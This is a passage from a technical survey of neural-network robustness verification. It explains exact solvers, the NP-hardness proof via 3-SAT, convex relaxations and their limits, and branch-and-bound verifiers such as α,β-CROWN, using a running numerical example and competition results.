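| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Average time (s) | Undecided images |
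|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional, certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | none |
| Small convolutional, PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 3.0% |
| Two hidden layers, PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | none |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 | 16.5% |

The network with 500 ReLUs was much harder to verify than the one with 48,064. The number of unstable neurons explains only part of this, since the two networks had about the same number. Before starting its main search, the solver also ruled out an average of nearly seven of the nine wrong classes on the large network, but none on the small one.

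The largest network in the paper had 107,496 ReLUs and classified the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The solver averaged 15 seconds per image and left 0.31% of images undecided. But this network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, so the result is weak evidence about accurate networks of that size.

### Following the linear pieces

A third approach passes the whole perturbation set through the network, cutting it wherever it crosses a kink. The verifier can represent each part as a star set, which consists of a centre, some direction vectors and linear inequalities on how far one may move along each direction. An affine layer changes the centre and the directions but not the inequalities. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier cuts the star in two by adding z ≤ 0 to one copy and z ≥ 0 to the other, then sets that neuron's output to zero in the first copy.

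In the running example, the star starts as the interval from −1 to 1. After the first affine layer, it contains the points (x + 1, x, x − 0.5).

1. The first coordinate is never negative, so h₁ leaves the star unchanged.
2. The second coordinate changes sign at x = 0. Cutting there gives (x + 1, 0, x − 0.5) for x up to 0 and (x + 1, x, x − 0.5) for x from 0.
3. The third coordinate is always negative in the left part, so it becomes 0 without another cut. The right part needs a cut at x = 0.5.

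The three resulting stars correspond to the three pieces of the margin. With c = 1.2, requiring the margin to be at most zero leaves x from 0.4 to 0.5 in one star and from 0.5 to 0.6 in another. The method therefore finds every counterexample, whereas Reluplex stops after finding one.

Two star-set tools in the annual verification competition, nnenum and NNV, also use approximations, according to their teams' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). NNV first tests sample inputs, then encloses the outputs approximately, and follows the exact pieces only if the approximation is inconclusive. The exact method skips combinations that contain no input, but it can produce an enormous number of stars when the perturbation set crosses many pieces.

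### What exact tools handle now

The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a serious obstacle. In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled every instance in that benchmark under rules that limit each benchmark to six hours in total. The properties and hardware differ from those in the Reluplex experiments, so we cannot calculate an exact speed-up. α,β-CROWN mostly propagates bounds through the network and splits on neurons when the bounds are too loose. Ladner and colleagues report that it still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with bounds from its own faster methods.

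Tools based mainly on exact enumeration have fallen behind. NNV came fifth in both 2025 and 2026. The other star-set tool, nnenum, came sixth of seven in 2025 and eleventh of thirteen in 2026. Marabou did not enter either year.

In 2025, the competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters, for the smallest in the SAT ReLU benchmark, to 138 million, for the image classifier VGGNet16. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000. Both star-set tools attempted VGGNet16 that year, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. With one pixel, the perturbation set has at most a few dimensions and may cross few kinks even in a very large network.

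### A logic problem inside a ReLU network

Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, and a polynomial-time method probably doesn't exist, because verification is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists, so proving robustness means proving that the answer is "no".

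Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found errors in both halves. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since one can check it by running the network. They didn't show that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Given the pattern, a linear program determines whether any input with that pattern is a counterexample. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, so this also proves that a short counterexample exists whenever there is any counterexample.

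The other half translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three terms by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the translation has to exclude values in between. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by computing

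ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only values of x close to 0 or 1 would pass. But at x = ½ both ReLUs are off, so the result is 0, which also passes. In fact every x from 0 to 1 does. If all the inputs are ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, which the network accepts as satisfied. Even an impossible formula would therefore seem to have a solution.

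Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty part with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals the distance from x to ½. Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches ½ only at the two ends. They then simplify the construction to a single hidden layer. For v variables and q clauses, it becomes the following margin:

M(x) = v/2 − Σ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] + Σ ReLU(1 − tⱼ)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Here tⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j, where a variable counts as xᵢ and its negation as 1 − xᵢ. The network has 2v + q ReLUs, two for each variable and one for each clause. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses an encoding with one hidden layer and this many ReLUs.

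Take the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)". It has three variables and two clauses, so the network has eight ReLUs:

M = 1.5 − |A − ½| − |B − ½| − |C − ½| + ReLU(1 − A − B − C) + ReLU(A + B − C − 1)

Each absolute value stands for two of the ReLUs. The table shows the margin at four inputs.

| A, B, C | Clauses | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | first one fails | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | second one fails | 1 |
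| 1, 0, 0 | both hold | 0 |
| ½, ½, ½ | not a true-or-false choice | 1.5 |

The margin can never be negative. The three distances add up to at most 1.5, and they reach 1.5 only if every variable is 0 or 1. The clause ReLUs add zero only if every clause contains at least one true term. The margin is therefore zero exactly when the input assigns true or false to every variable and satisfies the formula. Since a margin of zero counts as a counterexample, the network is robust if and only if no true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula. The argument is the same for any number of variables and clauses, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

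The perturbation set is a box of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½, so this is an ordinary local robustness problem. At the centre, both ReLUs for each variable are at their kinks and every clause ReLU is off. Software that sets ReLU′(0) = 0 therefore computes a gradient of exactly zero there, and PGD started at the centre would never move.

The problem remains NP-hard even for simple architectures. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs makes the problem easy, because it also limits the number of activation patterns. With no ReLUs, each verification question is a single linear program, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. The ReLUs' nonlinearity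 is therefore the source of the hardness in these networks, though this comparison doesn't show that a smooth nonlinearity would be easier.

### Networks with few inputs

Verifying a network with a single hidden layer takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. The 3-SAT construction doesn't rule this out, because it needs one input per variable. Each neuron's kinks form a hyperplane, and m hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most on the order of mᵈ regions. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) use this classical bound in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*. A verifier can solve one linear program per region.

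But the exponent of m, the number of neurons, is d, the number of inputs. A layer of 500 neurons creates at most 125,251 regions with two inputs and about 258 billion with five. A better algorithm might keep d out of the exponent, so that each extra input would multiply the running time by a factor that doesn't depend on m.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, essentially no method improves on enumerating the regions in how its running time depends on d, the number of inputs. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has only a few non-zero weights of moderate size. ACAS Xu has five inputs, few enough for clever enumeration, but under the same assumptions no general algorithm can handle dozens of inputs as efficiently.

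### What hardness does not show about trained networks

NP-completeness means that some networks are hard to verify, unless every problem in NP is easy, but it doesn't show that trained networks are among them. In the 3-SAT construction, every ReLU is unstable and the box covers the entire range of every input. When a verifier checks small changes to a photograph, only a few percent of the neurons may be unstable.

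*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification can remain hard when random noise is added to a network's weights. This addresses the concern that hand-built weights are too artificial to matter because a tiny random change could destroy the careful cancellations in a construction. The author made substantial use of language models to explore the proofs, and the result needs independent checking. Even if it is correct, adding random noise to a hard network doesn't produce the same kind of network as training on data.

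Translating a hard problem into a verification problem does not always produce hard instances. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of encoded logic formulas with between 2 and 100 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 2026. Similarly, logic solvers routinely handle large formulas even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

Training can also make verification easier. Froese and colleagues suggest building verification into training, or using architectures such as input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. The results of Tjeng and colleagues support the first suggestion. Of their two small convolutional networks, the one trained on a certified bound took about a fortieth as long to verify per image as the one trained on PGD examples.

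Even the easier network's unstable neurons allow up to about 2¹²¹ combinations for an average image, or more than 10³⁶. But the solver's search tree contained an average of only about two nodes per image, and the median was zero. For most images, the bounds calculated beforehand were enough to determine whether the network was robust.

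## How do relaxations replace the kinks, and how much do they lose?

Exact methods assign each unstable neuron to one of two cases, so the number of combinations doubles with each additional unstable neuron. A relaxation avoids this case split by replacing the equation h = max(0, z) with inequalities that hold for every z between l and u, on both sides of the kink. A lower bound derived from these inequalities is valid on every linear region, and deriving it doesn't require differentiating ReLU.

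The inequalities also allow pairs (z, h) that no ReLU produces, so a relaxed minimum of zero or below may lie at a point the network cannot reach and leave robustness undecided.

The methods below differ in which impossible points they allow. With c = 1.7, the margin in the running example is

m(x) = 0.7 + h₁ − 4h₂ + 6h₃

and its true minimum is 0.2, so a good enough relaxation would prove the network robust.

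### Intervals

Interval bound propagation records only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Suppose the inputs to an affine layer lie between the vectors l and u. In the formulas that Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, use to verify an image decoder for radio links, the layer's outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

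Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The split is necessary because a negative weight turns the highest input into the lowest output. A ReLU then maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, h₂ between 0 and 1, and h₃ between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is 0.7 + 0 − 4 + 0 = −3.3. No input comes close to this value, because h₁ = 0 requires x = −1 and h₂ = 1 requires x = 1.

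Intervals lose this information even where there are no kinks. For x between 0 and 0.5, every neuron is stable and the margin is 1.7 − 3x, with a minimum of 0.2. Intervals give a lower bound of 0.7 + 1 − 2 = −0.3, because they bound h₁ and h₂ separately even though the two rise together.

### Zonotopes

A verifier can keep track of the shared input by writing each neuron as a linear function of x plus an error. For an unstable ReLU, let λ = u/(u − l). Its graph lies between two parallel lines:

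λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope and touches the graph at the kink. For h₂ and h₃, this gives

h₂ = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂
h₃ = 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875e₃

where e₂ and e₃ can each take any value between −1 and 1. A set described in this way is a zonotope. Substituting both expressions into the margin gives 1.075 + 0.5x − e₂ + 1.125e₃, whose minimum is −1.55.

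This is much better than −3.3 because the terms in x partly cancel before the verifier takes the minimum. But the lower line allows negative outputs. At x = −1, for example, h₃ could be as low as −0.375.

### The triangle

The smallest convex set that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ λ(z − l)

A mixed-integer solver starts by minimising the margin under these inequalities, which is a linear program. In the example, the minimum is −0.8. In a deeper network, the verifier also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it can find by solving two more linear programs per neuron.

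Solving so many linear programs is slow. Li and colleagues point out that linear programming solvers usually run on ordinary processors, while modern verifiers bound thousands of sub-problems in parallel on graphics processors. Moving data between the two adds delay.

### Backward linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods that Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe as mathematically identical, avoid linear programming by keeping only one lower line. They use the triangle's upper side and replace its two lower sides with

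h ≥ αz, for some α between 0 and 1

The verifier then works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each unstable neuron with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative.
3. It substitutes the affine formula for each pre-activation, which gives a linear function of the layer before. It repeats these steps until only x remains.

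The result is a bound m(x) ≥ a·x + b that holds throughout the box. The minimum of a·x + b over the box is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

In the example, the upper line for h₂ gives −4h₂ ≥ −2x − 2, and the lower line for h₃ gives 6h₃ ≥ 6α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, the margin is at least −0.3 − x, whose minimum is −1.3. With α = 1, the bound is −3.3 + 5x, whose minimum is −8.3, far worse than the interval bound. DeepPoly uses whichever of the two values leaves the smaller area between the lines. For h₃, the area is 0.5 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1, so DeepPoly uses α = 0. Values of α between 0 and 1 can give a better bound, and a verifier can search for them by gradient ascent.

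Like backpropagation, the calculation passes coefficients backwards through the weights. Backpropagation multiplies them by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, while this calculation multiplies them by λ or α at unstable neurons. The constant b shifts the line down far enough to stay below the margin everywhere in the box, so the result is a proof rather than a local slope.

| Relaxation | Lower bound | Where the relaxed minimum lies | True margin there |
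|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −3.3 | no single input | none |
| Zonotope | −1.55 | x = −1 | 0.7 |
| Backward linear bounds, α = 0 for h₃ | −1.3 | x = 1 | 1.7 |
| Triangle linear program | −0.8 | x = 0.5 | 0.2 |

All four bounds are valid, but none proves that the network is robust.

### Where the triangle loses

The triangle program finds the right input, x = 0.5, but underestimates the margin there by 1. As in the mixed-integer program, h₃ takes its correct value, so the whole error comes from h₂. It sits on its upper line, (x + 1)/2, which is exact only at the ends of the range. Since h₂ has weight −4, the error in the margin is four times the gap between that line and the ReLU:

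| x | True h₂ | Upper line | Error in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is widest at the kink, where it equals −lu/(u − l). The error a neuron adds depends on where the relaxed minimum lies. Li and colleagues compare a neuron whose pre-activation runs from −2 to 18 with one that runs from −4 to 4. If the relaxed minimum puts the first at 8 and the second at 0, their gaps are 1 and 2, so the neuron with the narrower range adds twice the error.

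Errors also grow from layer to layer. Suppose the example's margin were the pre-activation of another ReLU. The margin never falls below 0.2, so that neuron would always be on. But the triangle program's lower bound is −0.8, so the verifier would have to treat the neuron as unstable.

### The single-neuron barrier

No method that relaxes each neuron separately, using only the range of that neuron's pre-activation, can give tighter bounds than the triangle program. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this barrier applies to most of the fast verifiers of the time, including some that seem to work quite differently.

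Some of those verifiers solve a dual problem. Instead of enforcing the equations that link the layers, they add each equation's violation, times a multiplier, to the objective, and then choose the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. The best dual bound equals the triangle program's bound, even if the verifier keeps the original ReLU instead of the triangle. This is because, for fixed multipliers, the objective at each neuron is a linear function of z and h. A linear function over a triangle has its minimum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so minimising over the graph gives the same answer as minimising over the triangle. Salman and colleagues prove the corresponding result for other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

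Better algorithms could still help if the results of fast methods were far from what the triangle allows. To check, Salman and colleagues solved the full triangle program, using separate linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processors.

The table shows their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed perturbation. A mixed-integer solver, given an hour per problem, provides a range that contains the true robust error. The last two columns give upper bounds on this error. The fast method is Wong and Kolter's dual method.

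| Training | ε | True robust error | Triangle program | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the network trained with PGD examples, solving the triangle relaxation perfectly improved the bound by about 10 percentage points. The exact solver proved robustness for at least another 27% of the images, which the triangle relaxation could not do. Most of the known loss therefore came from the relaxation itself.

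Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest safe radius around ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the radius the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance to the nearest counterexample PGD found. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These factors may overstate how much the relaxations lose, since PGD may have missed closer counterexamples.

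The main exception, in the third row of the table, is networks trained to minimise a certified bound. These networks adapt to the relaxation, and the loss from the barrier is then less than 3 percentage points. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier may not matter for networks trained this way, although the training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

### Relaxing several neurons together

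The triangle program treats h₂ and h₃ as if they were independent once x is fixed, but in the real network h₂ can't be high while h₃ is low unless x is in the right range. The following inequality links them:

3h₂ ≤ x + 1 + 2h₃

The inequality holds for every x between −1 and 1. When x is negative, the left side is 0. Between 0 and 0.5, it reduces to 3x ≤ x + 1, which is true up to x = 0.5. Above 0.5, both sides equal 3x. But the triangle program's solution, x = 0.5 with h₂ = 0.75 and h₃ = 0, violates the inequality, because the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1.5.

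This one extra inequality raises the linear program's minimum from −0.8 to 0.2, the exact answer. This proves the network robust without splitting into cases.

Such an inequality comes from the convex hull of several neurons' joint graph. The first method of this kind, k-ReLU (Singh and colleagues, 2019), relaxes up to k unstable neurons in a layer together. The computation grows quickly with k, because k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ activation patterns and the hull must enclose them all. A layer with 121 unstable neurons also contains 7,260 pairs and 287,980 groups of three, so a practical verifier can use only some of them.

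Another approach still relaxes one neuron at a time but considers its inputs separately. The triangle depends only on the pre-activation, a single number. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − y), with x and y between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation runs from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows an output of up to (x − y + 1)/2, which is 0.5 when x and y are both 1. But the output cannot exceed 1 − y, which is 0 at that point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents two verifiers based on inequalities of this type. In tests on a standard set of networks, the faster one outperformed the best possible verifier that relies on triangles.

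α,β-CROWN, today's strongest verifier, adds inequalities selectively. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, it relies on backward linear bounds and tightens them with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible points. The inequality linking h₂ and h₃ is one example.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU also satisfies three conditions that mention no cases:

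h ≥ 0, h − z ≥ 0, h(h − z) = 0

The third condition is quadratic, so a linear program can't express it. A semidefinite relaxation adds a variable for each product of two quantities, such as h² or the product of two neurons' outputs. It requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, computed from these variables, can't be negative. True products meet this condition, and the resulting problem is convex.

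The products let the relaxation represent dependencies between neurons, which matters when the perturbation set limits total Euclidean distance. In a ball, the further one input moves, the less the others can move. Backward linear bounds compute their lines on a box that encloses the ball, and in n dimensions the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

A layer of n neurons has about n² products, and the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, say that semidefinite methods are impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Their method uses only part of the semidefinite relaxation. It keeps the slopes of a backward linear bound and recalculates the constant so that the bound holds on the ball but not necessarily on the enclosing box. This adds one parameter per layer.

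For a single layer of ReLUs and a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, the old and new constants are

−ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁ and −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₂

where g contains the slopes. The first norm adds the absolute values of the negative slopes, and the second is their Euclidean length, which can be smaller by a factor of up to √n. Take −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1. Both slopes are −½, so the constant improves from −1 to −0.71. Adding the minimum of the linear part, −0.71, gives a lower bound of −1.71 with the old constant and −1.41 with the new one. The second is the true minimum, which the function reaches when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.71.

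Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per network. The table gives the share of images that each method proved to be correctly classified and robust, for a small fully connected network and for a convolutional network with about 65,000 neurons. PGD gives an upper limit on that share. Times are averages per image, except for the product of norms, which shows total time.

| Method | Small network, MNIST | Large network, CIFAR-10 |
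|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN (backward bounds with tuned α) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| Triangle program | 9% (75 s) | too slow |
| Product of the layers' norms | 29% (0.02 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% (18 min) | too slow |
| Upper limit from PGD | 54% | 72.5% |

On the small network, the triangle program and the full semidefinite relaxation used the same bounds on every pre-activation, so the difference between 9% and 53% comes from how they relax the ReLUs. On the large network, even a crude Lipschitz certificate proved far more than α-CROWN did. Chiu and colleagues had trained all the networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which favours that certificate, and backward bounds are weak against Euclidean perturbations. The results don't carry over to the box-shaped sets used in most benchmarks.

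Dropping dependencies in the input can loosen the bounds for other shapes too. In the radio links that Le and colleagues studied, fading rotates every transmitted symbol by the same unknown angle. Describing each symbol by its own interval ignores that the rotation is shared. When they gave the verifier the shared rotation as an extra linear layer, the median bound on the largest decoder's error fell from 0.46 to 0.27, even though the kinks were the same.

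### Can a better network make the relaxation exact?

The looseness of a relaxation depends on how a network computes its function, as well as on the function itself. Suppose a network has to limit x to the range from 0 to 1. It could compute either of these:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)
1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

The two formulas are equal for every x. For x between −1 and 3, interval arithmetic bounds the first between −2 and 3. In the second, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 3 and the outer one between 0 and 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1, which is exact. The nested ReLUs first cut off the values below 0, then those above 1.

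Baader and colleagues ask which functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly, meaning that the lower and upper bounds equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For continuous piecewise linear functions of one input, they give the following answers, some from earlier work.

| Relaxation | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every function |
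|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Backward linear bounds, α fixed at 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| All neurons in a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) proved that no ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every input interval. For example, the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has an upper bound of 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, where the true maximum is 1. However, the same three researchers had shown in 2020 that every continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are as close to exact as one likes.

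The last row explains why the inequality linking h₂ and h₃ works. A single hidden layer can represent any function of one input, and a linear function has the same minimum on a graph as on the graph's convex hull.

With two inputs, the triangle gives a loose bound even for a function as simple as max(x, y), which the obvious network computes as y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the triangle allows the ReLU to equal 0.5 when x and y are both 1, so the upper bound on the maximum is 1.5 instead of 1.

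Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network does better on every box. They assume that one does and derive a contradiction. Such a network has finitely many linear regions, so some point on the line x = y has a small neighbourhood in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Inside the neighbourhood, every neuron that switches depends only on x − y. They merge these neurons, layer by layer, into a single ReLU(x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds. The result is the obvious network, whose bounds are not exact, which contradicts the assumption.

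The same problem arises in reverse when a network combines several margins into their smallest using min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), a step that verifiers might take without thinking. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0. Bounding each margin separately avoids this loss.

Considering both inputs to the neuron together also solves the problem, because the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y brings the upper bound on max(x, y) back to 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs. But they prove that even an ideal relaxation, which computes the convex hull of each layer as a whole, can't bound every network exactly.

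Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network uses four more ReLUs to compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both neurons are on. The network's true minimum is 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the result is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

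Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the limit. Mao and colleagues consider relaxations that compute the hull of a fixed share, such as 99%, of the network's layers at once. They separate the two halves of the example with enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged that no single hull can cover both halves. Only a hull of the whole network is always exact, and finding it is as hard as the original problem. The theorem also holds for networks with sigmoid or tanh, which have no kinks. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs with Lean, a computer proof assistant.

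They also show that for any network and any one box, an equivalent network exists that the layer-by-layer hull bounds exactly. They construct it by clipping the output at its true minimum and maximum on that box, which must be known in advance. They present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but the comparison with Baader and colleagues' theorem is uneven, since that theorem requires exact bounds on every box. On one fixed box, clipping works for intervals too. If the network for max(x, y) clips its output at 0 and 1, interval bounds are exact on the unit square. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, the clipping has no effect, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 when the true maximum is 0.5.

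The negative theorem matters more for a verifier that cannot change the network. A fixed relaxation of this kind will fail on some networks however much computation it uses, so a complete verifier must also split the problem into cases.

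## Why do the strongest verifiers still use gradients?

Splitting a problem into cases can produce thousands of cases to bound, so the bounds must be both tight and quick to compute. α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, starts with backward linear bounds, which are fast, and tightens them by gradient ascent. It uses the gradient of the lower bound with respect to adjustable parameters, such as the slope α of the line below each unstable ReLU, whereas an attack uses the gradient of the margin with respect to the input.

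An attack that stops at a positive margin does not prove the network is robust unless that margin is known to be the global minimum. If gradient ascent on a lower bound stops early, the bound is looser but still valid, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound.

### Any multiplier gives a valid bound

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) built an early verifier on this property in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. It is a dual method of the kind described in the previous section, with a multiplier for each equation that links the layers. In the running example, let z₂ and z₃ be the inputs to h₂ and h₃, so that the equations are z₂ = x and z₃ = x − 0.5. With c = 1.7, the new objective is

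1.7 + x − 4ReLU(z₂) + 6ReLU(z₃) + μ₂(z₂ − x) + μ₃(z₃ − x + 0.5)

When both equations hold, the added terms are zero and the objective equals the margin. The verifier minimises over all values of x, z₂ and z₃ in their ranges, which include every combination the real network can produce. Its minimum therefore can't be higher than the true minimum margin, whatever the values of the multipliers μ₂ and μ₃. This property is known as weak duality.

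Without the equations, the three variables are independent, so the verifier can minimise over each one separately. If both multipliers are 0, the result is −3.3, the same as the interval bound. If μ₂ = 2 and μ₃ = −1, it is −0.8, the same as the triangle bound.

Dvijotham and colleagues improve the multipliers with a subgradient method, which is gradient ascent adapted to functions with kinks. They call their verifier "anytime" because it gives a valid bound whenever the user stops it.

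This search is also easier than an attack's. For any fixed x, z₂ and z₃, the objective is linear in the multipliers. The bound is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave in the multipliers and has no local maximum below the global one, no matter how many local maxima and minima the margin has.

### Tuning the slope of a line

α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that tunes the slopes, works on the backward linear bounds. In the running example, the upper line for h₂ and the lower line for h₃ give

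m(x) ≥ c − 2 − 3α + (6α − 1)x

The lowest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is

L(α) = c − 2 − 3α − |6α − 1|

Dvijotham and colleagues' objective gives this bound when μ₂ = 2 and μ₃ = −6α, so tuning α amounts to tuning a multiplier.

With c = 1.7, L rises from −1.3 at α = 0 to −0.8 at α = 1/6, then falls to −8.3 at α = 1. The slope changes from 3 to −9 at the peak, so the bound itself has a kink there.

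Gradient ascent can zigzag across this kink, as PGD did across the kink at x = 0.5. Starting at α = 0 with a step size of 0.02, it moves to 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18, and then back to 0. The zigzag does little harm, because the verifier can keep the best bound it has found, −0.92 at α = 0.18, and smaller steps will bring that bound closer to −0.8.

In deeper networks, the bound contains products of slopes from different layers, so it may not be concave in α. Gradient ascent can then stop well below the best bound, though the bound it reaches is still valid. α,β-CROWN also tunes the bounds on the hidden neurons together with the final bound. Narrower ranges for those neurons tighten the lines that enclose them.

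Even the best α gives only −0.8 in the example, so tuning α alone can't prove the network robust. The error comes from the upper line for h₂, which has no adjustable slope.

### Branch and bound

Splitting on h₂ removes that error. If h₂ is off, x is at most 0 and h₃ is off too, so the margin is at least 0.7. If h₂ is on, x is at least 0 and h₂ = x, which gives

m(x) ≥ 1.7 − 3α + (6α − 3)x

At α = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0.2 for every x. Both cases now have positive bounds, which proves the network robust.

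Any α from 0.44 to 0.56 would also have given a positive bound in the second case. A verifier that fixes α at 0 or 1, as DeepPoly does, would get a bound of −1.3 and have to split on h₃ as well, a split that gradient ascent avoids.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure on as many cases as necessary. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2018 that earlier exact methods, including Reluplex, fit the same scheme. A typical verifier keeps a list of sub-problems, which at first contains only the original problem:

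1. It takes a sub-problem from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin.
2. If the bound is positive, it discards the sub-problem, which can't contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, it finds the input where the linear bound is lowest and runs the real network on it. If the margin there is zero or negative, the verifier reports a counterexample and stops.
4. If the margin is positive, it chooses an unstable neuron and adds two sub-problems to the list, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

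If the list becomes empty, the network is robust. With k unstable neurons, the verifier may have to examine up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 sub-problems. When it has fixed every neuron in a sub-problem, only a linear program remains, which it can solve exactly.

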